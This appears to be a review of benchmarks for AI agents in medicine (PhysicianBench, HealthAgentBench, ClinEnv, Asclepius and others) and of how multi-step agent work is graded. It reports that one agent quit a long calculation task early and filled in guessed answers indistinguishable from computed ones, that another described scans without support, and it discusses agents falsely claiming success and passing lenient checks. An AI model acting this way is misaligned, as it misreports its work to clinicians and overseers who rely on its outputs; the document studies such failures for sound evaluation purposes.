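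Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six. It retrieved the relevant records but wrongly concluded from a raised level of the hormone renin that the adrenal glands themselves had failed. The fault was in the signals from the pituitary gland. The same batch of results included the patient's aldosterone, which the adrenal glands still produce in that condition. The agent recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that this patient did not need and that can raise blood pressure. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never placed the order.

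Across all 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest average score over three runs, 46.3%, but it completed only 28% of the tasks in all three. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 29.3%. The best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 18.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 scored about 6% and 5%. Most of the stronger models found treatment planning harder than diagnosis. Opus 4.6, for example, completed 44% of the diagnostic tasks but only 21% of the planning tasks. The benchmark also reports scores by specialty, but these are not very informative, since the cardiology score is based on only six tasks.

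Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's lead partly to more thorough searching. GPT-5.5 made 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Opus 4.6 and 16 for Opus 4.7. Searching can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K2.6 also made 42 calls per task and completed only 17% of tasks. In June 2026 the public leaderboard still listed the same 12 models, so the 46% comes from agents older than GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

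### How the consultations went wrong

Kameron Black, who worked on both benchmarks, told Stanford HAI that hospitals need to know how often agents make mistakes, and what kinds, before using them. On average across the 12 models in *PhysicianBench*, 50% of the failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning. Orders accounted for 19%, documentation for 18% and finding data for 12%. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck.

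That conclusion also depends on what share of all checkpoints test reasoning. In the adrenal task, three of the six do. If that is typical, reasoning checkpoints would account for half of the failures even if they were no harder than the others. A failure rate for each type of checkpoint would show whether they are harder.

In the closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, the models seldom reached a wrong conclusion, so the adrenal case is unusual. Far more often, their answers were broadly right but left out something the criteria required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. GPT-5.5 included the required items more reliably and stuck more closely to the record. In one case, Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug when the record listed one.

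How serious such an omission is depends on what is missing and who reads the plan. A specialist reviewing it might add a missing follow-up test in seconds, in which case the plan would still have saved some time despite failing the task. But omissions are easy to overlook. A reader can see a wrong dose on the page, but will notice a missing monitoring plan only if they remember that there should be one.

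In the most common failure with orders, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order, as happened with the cardiology referral. This seems especially risky because a colleague who read the note would probably assume that someone had arranged the referral.

### Scans, slides and tables

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, tested newer models on a wider range of work. Its 75 tasks, in nine categories, involve data such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides and large tables of patient data. The agent works at a command line, with the data in a folder and some general analysis software. The instructions specify what to deliver but not how to produce it.

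To guard against cheating in the October 2026 version, the correct answers are in a separate container that the agent cannot reach, and the agent has no web access beyond the connection to its own language model. The builders renamed files whose names would have revealed the source. Before accepting a task, they ran trial agents on it and checked the logs for shortcuts and ambiguous questions.

Six agents each attempted all 75 tasks once. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 (57.3%), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 each, and GPT-6 Sol completed 31. The older GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 26 and 24. With only one attempt per task, the difference between 43 and 38 could easily be due to chance, but the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is large.

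| Category | Tasks | What counts as a pass | Opus 5.5 | Best of the six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a chest X-ray report | 10 | No significant error left, by a majority of five LLM-judge votes | 5 | 6 |
| Finding abnormalities on a chest CT | 10 | Every label correct | 2 | 3 |
| Finding knee injuries on MRI | 10 | All six answers correct | 2 | 2 |
| Marking tumour areas on a slide | 10 | F1 of at least 0.90 | 9 | 9 |
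| Picking out slides with tumour | 10 | Exactly the right slides out of eight | 5 | 6 |
| Auditing records for errors | 8 | Every planted error found | 4 | 4 |
| Calculating answers from records | 6 | Every answer correct | 6 | 6 |
| Predicting new diagnoses | 6 | At least as good as a reference model | 5 | 6 |
| Predicting cancer survival | 5 | Better than two reference models on three measures | 5 | 5 |

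The agents were strongest at building predictive models. In one task, an agent gets the histories of Stanford patients and has an hour to build a model that predicts who will receive a first diagnosis of high blood pressure within a year. The model's score is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who receives the diagnosis than to one who does not. To pass, the agent has to match a standard method that counts past events in each history and fits decision trees to the counts. Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.746, and the standard method scored 0.673. Every agent passed at least seven of the 11 prediction tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed all of them.

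No agent passed more than three of the ten CT tasks or two of the ten MRI tasks. Agents loaded the scans, viewed them slice by slice and enlarged suspicious areas, but their answers still didn't match the reference answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents have trouble recognising subtle abnormalities and combining evidence from different slices. They don't attribute every failure to poor vision, because the software sometimes dropped earlier images from the model's context. In one MRI run, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged that it had described images without support.

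The gap between prediction and scan reading is hard to measure because their pass rules differ so much. A prediction has to match or beat an existing method, however good or bad that method is. For pancreatic cancer, Sonnet 5.5 failed with an AUROC of 0.898 because the reference scored 0.920, although the model ranked patients much better than the one that passed for high blood pressure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't make a prediction accurate enough to use in a clinic.

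A CT task allows no mistakes. Opus 5.5 failed one after getting five of six labels right and missing a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. The rule for tumour slides tolerates small errors, and Sonnet 5.5 passed one of those tasks after wrongly marking seven squares of tissue and missing one. The builders took the CT labels from phrases in radiologists' reports, and where the agent and a label disagreed, nobody has independently checked which was right. The logs point to a real weakness with CT and MRI, but the table exaggerates it relative to the other categories.

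For the audit tasks, the builders planted errors, such as impossible values and misplaced decimal points, in eight tables with more than 800,000 rows in total. To pass, an agent must find every planted error, but up to 90% of the rows it flags can be false alarms. On the largest audit, Opus 5.5 found all 69 errors, and about four in five of the rows it flagged did contain errors. Sonnet 5.5 found 58, and ten of the 11 it missed were misplaced decimal points in prescriptions, perhaps the errors a hospital would most want to catch.

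The builders also discarded any category in which every agent passed every task. This keeps the benchmark useful for comparing models but lowers the overall score, so the 57.3% is not an estimate of how much health-care data work an agent can do.

### The same 51 questions, apart and together

In the calculation tasks, the agent answers 51 questions about patients in a hospital database, for example by computing severity scores that combine several measurements. It gets 1,020 worked examples that show which time windows, units and conventions to use. Five tasks divide the questions by type, and a sixth includes all 51 with the same one-hour limit, which makes the set a small experiment on workload.

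Claude Opus 5 answered 48 of the 51 questions correctly when they came in five groups, but only 27 when they came all together. Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both ways. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 41 to 37, while the other three agents gained one to three correct answers. Each agent ran each version only once, so the smaller changes may be noise.

According to the log, Opus 5 stopped after 14 minutes, although it had an hour. By then it had calculated 27 answers, 25 of them correctly. For the other 24 questions, it filled in the most common answer from the worked examples, which was right for two of them. Opus 5.5 assigned groups of calculations to four copies of itself, worked out the rest and merged the results.

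Opus 5 could evidently do most of these calculations, since it had done them in smaller groups, but it didn't keep calculating to the end of a long list. This failure would be worrying on a ward, because a guess looks the same as a calculated result on the finished sheet. A hospital that had tested the agent on one type of question at a time would have had no warning. The result supports testing an agent on the amount of work it will receive in practice, although one run can't show how often Opus 5 would behave this way.

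### Insurance forms and faxes

Much hospital work happens outside the patient record, in systems without an interface like FHIR. Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) watched staff at work for more than 100 hours, then built *HealthAdminBench*, which imitates a record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. Its 135 tasks cover requests for an insurer's approval, appeals against refused claims, and orders for medical equipment. In the main test, the agent sees only screenshots and has to click and type.

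The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's own software for computer use, completed 36.3% of the tasks. The same model completed about 15% in the researchers' simpler scaffold. GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's software passed the most individual steps (82.8%), but a whole task fails if one document is missing or one code is wrong, as a real submission might. Agents often avoided downloading and uploading files, even when the task required it. They also forgot details from the record by the time they had to enter them in an insurer's form, even though they had a place to keep notes.

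These results date from April 2026, and training on similar tasks may improve them considerably. When Bedi and colleagues trained a small open model on 100 of the tasks, its score on the remaining 35 rose by 23 percentage points to 40%, higher than any model scored in that test without such training. The imitation websites are easier than real ones in some respects, because they never change their layout, log the agent out or require it to prove that it is human.

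### What a copied record leaves out

Most of these environments leave out the other people involved in medicine. The *PhysicianBench* agent can send a message to a patient or a colleague, but nobody replies. A real endocrinologist might ask the patient whether she had been taking her tablets. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) criticises earlier medical benchmarks because most supply all the information at the start and never let a patient add to it. Newer benchmarks restore some of that conversation with simulated patients, which are language models that play a patient from a written case. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that *MedAgentBench* does not test how teams of staff coordinate.

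The records are also more dependable than many real ones. *MedAgentBench* contains no clinical notes, and it leaves out drugs prescribed "as needed" so that the remaining orders roughly match what patients received. On a real ward, it can take work to find out whether a patient received a drug. *PhysicianBench* includes notes and removes some entries, but reviewers confirmed that the facts in each solution appear in the record. Its source cases also favour problems that can be solved from the record, because doctors request an e-consult when a specialist has a good chance of answering from the chart. They are more likely to send the patient in person when someone needs to examine a lump or watch the patient walk.

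These environments don't change on their own while the agent works. In *PhysicianBench*, only the agent changes the record, so no new result arrives halfway through a plan and no nurse reports that the patient has become confused. The agent also has one task at a time, whereas a hospital doctor may be caring for a dozen patients and answering a pager. These scores therefore don't measure how well an agent handles interruptions. It might cope better than a tired doctor, or it might lose track, as Opus 5 did with its list of questions.

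Finally, nobody in the benchmark is responsible for the outcome. Jiang and colleagues describe a future in which an agent prepares orders for a physician to review and sign. But the *PhysicianBench* agent acts under a fictional doctor's name, and its orders take effect without a signature. The benchmark therefore measures unsupervised work, which a hospital is unlikely to allow at first, and doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes a supervising doctor would catch. Its pass mark also doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake could do. In the adrenal task, a plan that omits the follow-up date and a plan that recommends fludrocortisone can fail the same checkpoint, but the second could injure a patient, and a doctor who signed it might be held responsible for the injury.

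## Simulating patients and hospital shifts

A finished chart reveals part of the diagnosis, because someone has already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to order. In the adrenal case from *PhysicianBench*, the record contained results for renin and aldosterone, two hormones that doctors rarely measure unless they are thinking about the adrenal glands. The agent had to interpret the results, but it didn't have to think of ordering the tests. A chart also leaves out most of the questions that turned up nothing useful, and it puts the patient's account into medical terms.

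In a clinic, the doctor starts with a complaint such as chest pain and has to find out the rest. CRAFT-MD tests models through conversation, and Harvard Medical School quotes its senior author, Pranav Rajpurkar, as saying that models excel at board exams but "struggle with the basic back-and-forth of a doctor's visit". Several newer benchmarks test this skill by withholding information until the agent asks for it.

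### Questioning a model-played patient

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) splits each written case among three language models. One plays the patient and is given the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis. The second is given the examination findings and test results, and the third, the moderator, is given the correct diagnosis. The agent under test plays the doctor and starts with only a brief objective, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath. It has 20 turns, each for one question or test request, and must then name a diagnosis. The moderator judges whether this is the same disease as the correct diagnosis.

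On 215 cases based on US licensing exam questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62% and GPT-4 52%. Three physicians working under the same rules averaged 54%, but their scores varied greatly. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the experiments on the set-up are still useful. GPT-4's accuracy was 25% with 10 turns, 52% with 20 and 43% with 30. With 10 turns, the agent sometimes gave no diagnosis. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the longer conversation may explain the drop at 30 turns, although with 215 cases some of it could be chance.

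They also measured how much of the information in the original exam question GPT-4 obtained. It got 67% on average, 72% when its diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong. Missing facts therefore seem to explain some of the errors, but these percentages can't show how many, because they count a decisive symptom the same as a trivial one.

### Putting a price on tests

AgentClinic limits the number of requests but counts a brain scan the same as a question about sleep. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) added prices. Its benchmark, from Microsoft AI, uses 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The agent reads two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then gives one final diagnosis.

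A language model called the Gatekeeper answers from the full case file. It reveals only what the agent specifically requests, so a request for a "CBC" (a complete blood count) gets a result, but a request for "blood work" does not. The published cases don't contain every test a sensible doctor might order. At first the Gatekeeper replied that such results were not available, which let the agent infer that it had departed from the original doctors' workup. Nori and colleagues then had it invent results that fitted the case, without marking them as invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the Gatekeeper doesn't leak diagnoses, but its invented results can't be checked against real ones because those tests were never done.

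Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct because treatment would stay largely the same. Tests are priced at what one large US health system charged in 2023. Each visit costs $300 and covers all the questions the agent asks before it next orders a test.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
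| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which a single model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered tests including a brain MRI, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer with a blood test and spent $795.

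For o3, the gain in accuracy without a budget was not statistically significant, but the saving was large. The result therefore mainly shows that o3 had been ordering unnecessary tests. A benchmark that counted only correct diagnoses would not have shown this.

The comparison with physicians is much weaker. All 21 were generalists facing cases chosen for their difficulty, and they could not use search engines, online reference works or language models. They also worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the table's figures for the models cover all 304. Every patient in the benchmark has something seriously wrong, so an agent that suspected rare diseases too readily would not be penalized. In general practice, such an agent would send many healthy people for biopsies.

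### A hospital stay, one decision at a time

A hospital doctor's work often starts with naming the disease. *CLINENV* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests the decisions that follow, using 3,509 real admissions to one US medical centre. It divides each stay into stages that end where the hospital's doctors made a decision, such as starting a drug or carrying out a procedure. In the last stage, the agent must give the diagnoses.

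At each stage the agent can question four other agents, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. The patient describes symptoms and history in everyday language. The nurse reports vital signs, fluids and drugs given, the laboratory returns results for tests the agent names, and the history agent summarizes earlier admissions. The benchmark tells the agent how many drugs, procedures or diagnoses the stage requires, and the agent then submits its decisions. Before the next stage, it learns what the real doctors did. This stops one early mistake from ruining the whole case, but it also means the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own choices.

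ClinEnv scores decisions and information seeking separately. The decision score, from 0 to 1, compares the agent's submissions with the hospital record. A related drug or diagnosis earns partial credit, but starting a drug the doctors stopped earns nothing. For information seeking, a language model lists the key facts in the records behind each source and calculates the share that came out in the agent's conversations.

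| Model | Decision score | Key facts found | Turns per stage | Laboratory spending wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 43% | 9.0 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.258 | 21% | 6.8 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.254 | 33% | 4.4 | 4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.228 | 18% | 7.6 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.226 | 14% | 14.1 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.202 | 21% | 8.3 | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.197 | 14% | 8.8 | 13% |

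A benchmark that scored only the outcome would rate GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano as equals, even though nano found about 50% more facts in fewer turns. The difference matters to a hospital because an agent can often match the record by proposing what doctors usually do for similar patients. That agent would then make mistakes with an unusual patient because it never asked for the one result that was out of the ordinary.

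Finding more facts does not clearly improve decisions. Across the seven models, scores for finding facts and for making decisions rise together (a correlation of 0.87), but from one stage to another they are almost unrelated (0.08). Stronger models are better at both asking and deciding, which could explain the correlation across models even if an extra fact in a given stage seldom changes the decision. Lu and colleagues conclude that clinical judgement limits the agents more than access to information does. In later stages, GPT-5.4 went from about four queries to more than fifty, while its score on treatment decisions fell from 0.21 at the first such stage to below 0.03 by the fourth.

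That conclusion depends on what counts as a key fact. Each source's records contain about 33, whether or not they bear on the decision, so an agent that asks only the one question that settles the decision scores low on information seeking. The weak correlation could mean that information hardly matters, or that the score measures thoroughness when the useful skill is knowing what to ask. A better process score would count only the facts that the decision depends on. Liang (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*, also scores the process and argues that this reveals failures that single-turn benchmarks miss.

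The decision score also has a problem, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge: it can count a reasonable alternative as a miss, because the benchmark accepts only one team's choice. This partly explains why GPT-5.4 scored 0.51 on diagnoses but only 0.10 on drugs. In one example, a patient with pancreatitis was in severe pain and unable to eat. Of the agent and the team, one started a painkiller and the other started intravenous fluids. The agent scored zero, though the patient plausibly needed both.

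Simulations also run into difficulty when an agent requests a test the real patient never had. In a published transcript, GPT-5.4 requests iron studies, a standard test for anaemia, for a woman with the condition. No result is available because her doctors never ordered the test, and ClinEnv counts such requests as waste. Nori and colleagues had stopped replying that a result was unavailable because this reveals which path the original doctors took. Inventing a result avoids the hint but makes the patient partly fictional.

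### Twelve patients and four beds

The simulations above give the agent one patient at a time, and the patient gets no worse if treatment is late. In the Clinical Environment Simulator, time advances with every turn, and several patients need care at once. *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test agents on a six-hour emergency department shift, divided into 72 turns of five simulated minutes. The agent is the only physician and has four beds, six nurses and one CT scanner for twelve patients, who arrive at different times.

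A full history and examination takes ten minutes of the physician's shift, and laboratory results take between 15 minutes and about two hours (cultures take a day). Patients get worse if the agent doesn't complete the critical actions before a hidden deadline, which falls between 30 and 60 minutes for a severely ill patient and between 90 and 120 minutes for a moderately ill one. Their vital signs start to drift after the deadline and recover once the agent completes those actions. A severely ill patient can eventually trigger an emergency that occupies the physician for 20 to 30 minutes while everyone else waits.

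After the shift, a language model grades each patient's care from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, critical actions, timeliness and disposition (whether the agent sent the patient to the right place afterwards). With clinical tools and a hand-written operating manual, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 averaged 4.39 for diagnosis and 4.52 for disposition, but 3.34 for timeliness and 2.94 for critical actions. Without the manual and tools, its critical-action score was 2.69, and Codex scored 1.59.

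The agent usually knew what was wrong but didn't do enough about it. One patient arrived with atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder, and a very fast pulse. The agent diagnosed it correctly and ordered heparin and fluids, but nothing to slow the heart. The pulse rose from 135 to 153 and blood oxygen fell from 95% to 86%. Such lapses became more common during the shift, with the share of patients sent on after the agent ordered at most one treatment rising from 16% in the first two hours to 57% in the last two. Opus 5 behaved similarly in *HealthAgentBench* when it gave up on a long list of calculations that it could do in smaller groups.

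Yuan and colleagues then gave the agent a reference library of treatments, three specialised sub-agents and a manual that another agent had rewritten after reviewing earlier shifts. On the same patients, the late figure fell from 57% to 12%, so the workload alone did not make the lapses unavoidable. Critical actions rose to 3.67 across all ten groups of patients. On the four groups not used to rewrite the manual, the gain was 0.63 points.

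Each version of the agent worked each shift only once, so the results for individual shifts could easily change on a rerun. A deeper concern is that the same model, GPT-4.1, generates the patients' physiology and grades their care. Yuan and colleagues had four other models regrade the records and found similar gains, so a quirk of GPT-4.1's grading is unlikely to explain them. But if GPT-4.1 simulates an untreated patient's decline at the wrong speed, all five models are grading records of unrealistic patients.

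### Do simulated patients behave like people?

Real patients may be vague about when their pain started, get a drug's name wrong, or not mention their drinking. The Gatekeeper always discloses what is in the file, so the panel that solved the hand sanitizer case could rely on an honest answer, whereas a patient on a ward might well have denied drinking the sanitizer.

Many simulations deliberately rule out such behaviour. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, the patient model must stay within the case file and not introduce unsupported symptoms in the standard setting. This rule makes sense because if the patient invents a fever, the listed diagnosis may no longer be the best answer, and the grader will mark down an agent that reasoned correctly. But the rule also removes patients' honest mistakes, which doctors spend much of their time sorting out.

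Simulated patients sometimes make mistakes that real patients are unlikely to make. In the ClinEnv transcript of the woman with anaemia, her doctors have already passed a camera into her stomach when the agent asks whether she has had an endoscopy. She says she doesn't think so, and the nurse finds no record of one either. She probably answers this way because the patient model is given only her background and the history she gave on arrival. A real patient might forget the name of the procedure, but she would probably remember that something had happened.

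Builders can script difficult behaviour into simulated patients. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* gives each patient a medical, a linguistic and a behavioural profile. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which uses simulated patients for training as well as testing, notes that real patients often overstate or understate their concerns and misjudge how severe their symptoms are. Its simulated patients keep their replies under about 50 words, raise one concern at a time and answer only the first of several questions. Patients who follow these rules are probably more realistic than ones who recite their whole history. But an agent trained on them may learn to rely on the rules, even where real people behave differently.

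Language models don't always play a difficult patient when told to. Schmidgall and colleagues gave some simulated patients biases, such as distrust of the doctor or a conviction from reading online that they had cancer. With GPT-4 in both roles, the patients' cognitive biases lowered accuracy only from 52% to 48%. This could mean that the doctor coped well or that the patient wasn't very difficult. In the tests of gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused to follow the instruction in 25 of 215 conversations, and the researchers suspect that its safety training makes it a poor stand-in for a biased person.

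There is little direct evidence that simulated patients are realistic. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the AgentClinic study, rated 20 of its conversations and gave the patient 6.7 out of 10. They said it talked too much and repeated the doctor's questions. In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents offer potential*, 20 medical students interviewed both a patient played by a model and trained volunteers through the same text interface, without knowing which was which. The model scored slightly higher for keeping to the case script, 4.32 against 4.08. That is a fair result for teaching, where the script is the standard, but real patients don't follow one. A text interface also hides cues, such as a pause or a glance at a spouse, that might make a doctor ask again.

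Neither study compares simulated patients with people who are ill. One reason to expect a difference is a study, cited by Lu and colleagues, in which accuracy dropped dramatically when people played the patient, compared with models working alone. In a commentary in NEJM AI, Rodman, Zwaan, Olson and Manrai call for human validation.

The choice of patient model may also affect the score. A GPT-4 doctor scored 52% with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with a GPT-3.5 patient and 46% with a Mixtral patient. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they may also arise because GPT-4 patients give more informative answers. In the transcripts, a GPT-4 patient asked about recent infections mentioned two colds and a stomach bug, while GPT-3.5 patients more often just repeated the question as a denial. Schmidgall and colleagues recommend testing each agent against several patient models. *Benchmarking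 large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* instead used GPT-4o-mini for every role except the doctor, on the grounds that those roles are simpler. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the original ones.

### Why builders use simulations anyway

Simulated patients are needed because nobody can repeatedly test an unsafe system on real ones. Every new model has to go through ClinEnv's 9,297 stages. No patient could answer the same questions that often, and none should receive care from an agent that might forget to treat them. The emergency department simulation also depends on letting neglected patients get worse, which no ethics committee would approve with real people.

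This is a strong argument for using simulations to find failures. An agent that fails to slow a racing heart in a simulated patient who describes every symptom clearly is unlikely to do better with a confused patient. A good score is harder to interpret, because the simulation may have been easier than the clinic in the ways that matter.

Human validation is still possible on a smaller scale. Medical schools already use standardized patients, people trained to act out a case, and *ResidencyRL* presents its simulator as a scalable alternative to them. Developers could run a few dozen cases with both actors and a patient simulator, then check whether the same agents perform best and whether they miss the same facts. Bad advice from an agent wouldn't harm the actors. Actors can be told to mumble, contradict themselves or hide a drinking problem, but they are also following instructions. Their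 conversations would still need to be compared with recorded consultations, in which patients had their own reasons for leaving things out.

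## Grading work with many steps

An agent that finishes a consultation or a replication leaves behind changed records, files, numbers and prose, and no single method grades all of these well. Benchmark builders have four main options and often combine them within one task. A program can inspect the final state, a program can compare the agent's answer with a reference answer, a language model (an *LLM judge*) can apply written criteria, or human experts can read the work.

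### What each kind of grader catches and misses

A program that inspects the final state is the best protection against an agent that reports work it never did. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. But it checks only what its programmer thought to check. A query for one potassium order of 40 mEq would miss that the agent had also cancelled the patient's insulin. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise builders to check that the rest of the environment has not changed, and to accept every end state that a successful agent could reach.

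Tests of computer code have the same weakness. KernelBench has agents write fast programs for graphics processors and tests each program on random numbers. It never varied the shape of the tables that held the numbers or their layout in memory, so programs that would fail on other layouts passed. Maintainers reviewing code that passed its tests also look for qualities that no test covers.

Comparison with a reference answer suits questions that have one short answer, but the right strictness is hard to set. An exact match rejects "5.4%" when the key is "5.4". A rule that accepts any reply containing the right text also accepts "not 5.4" or a list of every possible value. On a few τ-bench tasks, an agent could pass by printing the entire database. *PhysicianBench* uses a more careful version for some checkpoints. A program calculates the correct value, such as a stroke risk score, from the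 patient's record, and a language model only finds the number that the agent wrote in its note.

LLM judges can grade work that has no short answer, such as whether a treatment plan includes adequate monitoring. Their verdicts can change from one run to the next, and persuasive writing can mislead them. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which LLM judges had to spot agents falsely claiming success. The judges gave too much weight to confident language, and no set-up exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing.

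Experts can notice faults and accept good solutions that nobody anticipated. But they are slow and expensive, they sometimes disagree, and few benchmark builders can afford to bring them back to grade every new model. Builders therefore tend to use experts earlier, to write the criteria and check the judge that will apply them.

### PaperBench: 8,316 items and a tested judge

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to research replication, with agents replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The agent receives each paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at the authors' code. It writes its own code and a script that runs all the experiments. The benchmark then runs the script on a fresh machine to separate results the code produces from results the agent typed into a file.

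The researchers worked with one of each paper's original authors to write a tree-shaped rubric. The top level covers the paper's core contributions, the branches are the separate experiments, and each leaf is one pass-or-fail requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, and each tree took several weeks to write. Each leaf requires that the code looks correct, that it ran, or that the results match the paper's. Items are weighted by their importance relative to their neighbours, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it.

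Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a side experiment with weight 1, and each has three equally weighted leaves, for code, execution and results. An agent writes and runs the main experiment but gets the wrong results, and it never starts the side experiment. It scores two-thirds on the first branch and zero on the second, so its total is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 50%, even though it has reproduced no findings. Starace and colleagues included the code and execution leaves so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. This makes the benchmark better at tracking progress, but a score of 50% does not mean that half the findings were replicated.

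Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues had a language model, o3-mini, grade each leaf separately after reading the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files. They tested this judge on human-graded attempts at five papers. Its grades matched the human grades on 83% of the items, and it cost about $66 per attempt. A larger model, o1, matched on 84% and cost about $830. Starace and colleagues consider o3-mini a reasonable stand-in for a human grader, though less accurate than an expert.

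Even with about 400 items per paper, a judge that errs on one item in six could raise a weak agent's score. If the judge were wrong 17% of the time on good and bad work alike, an agent that met 20% of the requirements would score about 30%. Benchmark papers should therefore report the judge's agreement with people separately for work that deserved to pass and work that did not.

A new judge also makes scores harder to compare over time. In the original study's main set-up, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, while o1 reached 24.4% in a scaffold that did not let it stop early. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported 33.7% for their own multi-agent system and 29.5% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Some of the improvement could come from more lenient grading. A full 20-paper evaluation with their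 grading set-up cost about $832, which they say limits how often they can repeat it.

### When one miss fails the whole task

PaperBench averages its items, whereas *PhysicianBench* counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. *PhysicianBench* has 670 checkpoints across 100 tasks, or 6.7 per task on average. If an agent passes each checkpoint with probability q and its errors are independent, it completes a task with n checkpoints with probability qⁿ. If q were 89%, an illustrative value that Liu and colleagues did not measure, the agent would complete a task of average length with probability 0.89 to the power 6.7, or about 46%, matching the best model's score.

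| Chance of passing each checkpoint | Tasks completed, with 6.7 independent checkpoints |
|---|---|
| 80% | 22% |
| 89% | 46% |
| 95% | 71% |
| 98% | 87% |
| 99% | 93% |

When an agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every step, a modest improvement at each step can look like a large one in the total score. Grading errors also compound. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct checkpoints, a flawless agent scores only 71%. Requiring every step to pass would be impractical for PaperBench, where an agent that met each of 416 requirements with 99% probability would fully replicate about 1.5% of papers.

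Independence is only an approximation because errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads a hormone result will probably choose the wrong drug and then write the wrong plan, failing three checkpoints through one mistake. Liu and colleagues found that most documentation failures followed from earlier errors in this way. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If half the tasks had a pass rate of 98% per checkpoint and the other half 80%, the average would still be 89%, but the agent would complete about 55% of the tasks instead of 46%. The repeated runs also suggest that difficulty varies. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three runs, but it would have completed only about 10% in all three if every task were equally hard for it.

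The total score is therefore a poor measure of accuracy at each step. If every failed task had exactly one failed checkpoint, a score of 46% would mean that the agent passed 92% of checkpoints. If the agent had failed every checkpoint in those tasks, it would have passed only about 46%. A hospital would want to know which was closer to the truth, because an agent that usually misses one item needs different supervision from one that gets either everything right or everything wrong.

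Partial credit is more misleading than requiring every step to pass when the steps are worth little without each other, or when one bad step can undo the good ones. A treatment plan that passes five checkpoints but recommends a dangerous drug in the sixth would score 83%, even though it could harm the patient. In research, code that never produces a result has limited value. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades only the code, on which o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. The correlation between the two scores was 0.48, even though the full score includes the code items.

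Strict pass-or-fail scoring is more misleading when incomplete work is still useful. For example, a researcher may be able to use a working data pipeline even if the last experiment failed. Strict scoring can also put every agent near zero, which hides differences between them. The grader already has to mark every checkpoint, so builders can report both strict and partial-credit scores without extra grading. They can also make the safety-critical checkpoints compulsory and average the rest, although someone then has to decide which ones are critical.

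### An audit of ten benchmarks

The main evidence that graders fail in practice is an audit of ten popular open-source agent benchmarks by Zhu and colleagues. They checked each benchmark against a list of requirements and found flawed task validity in seven, flawed outcome validity in seven, and gaps in how all ten reported results.

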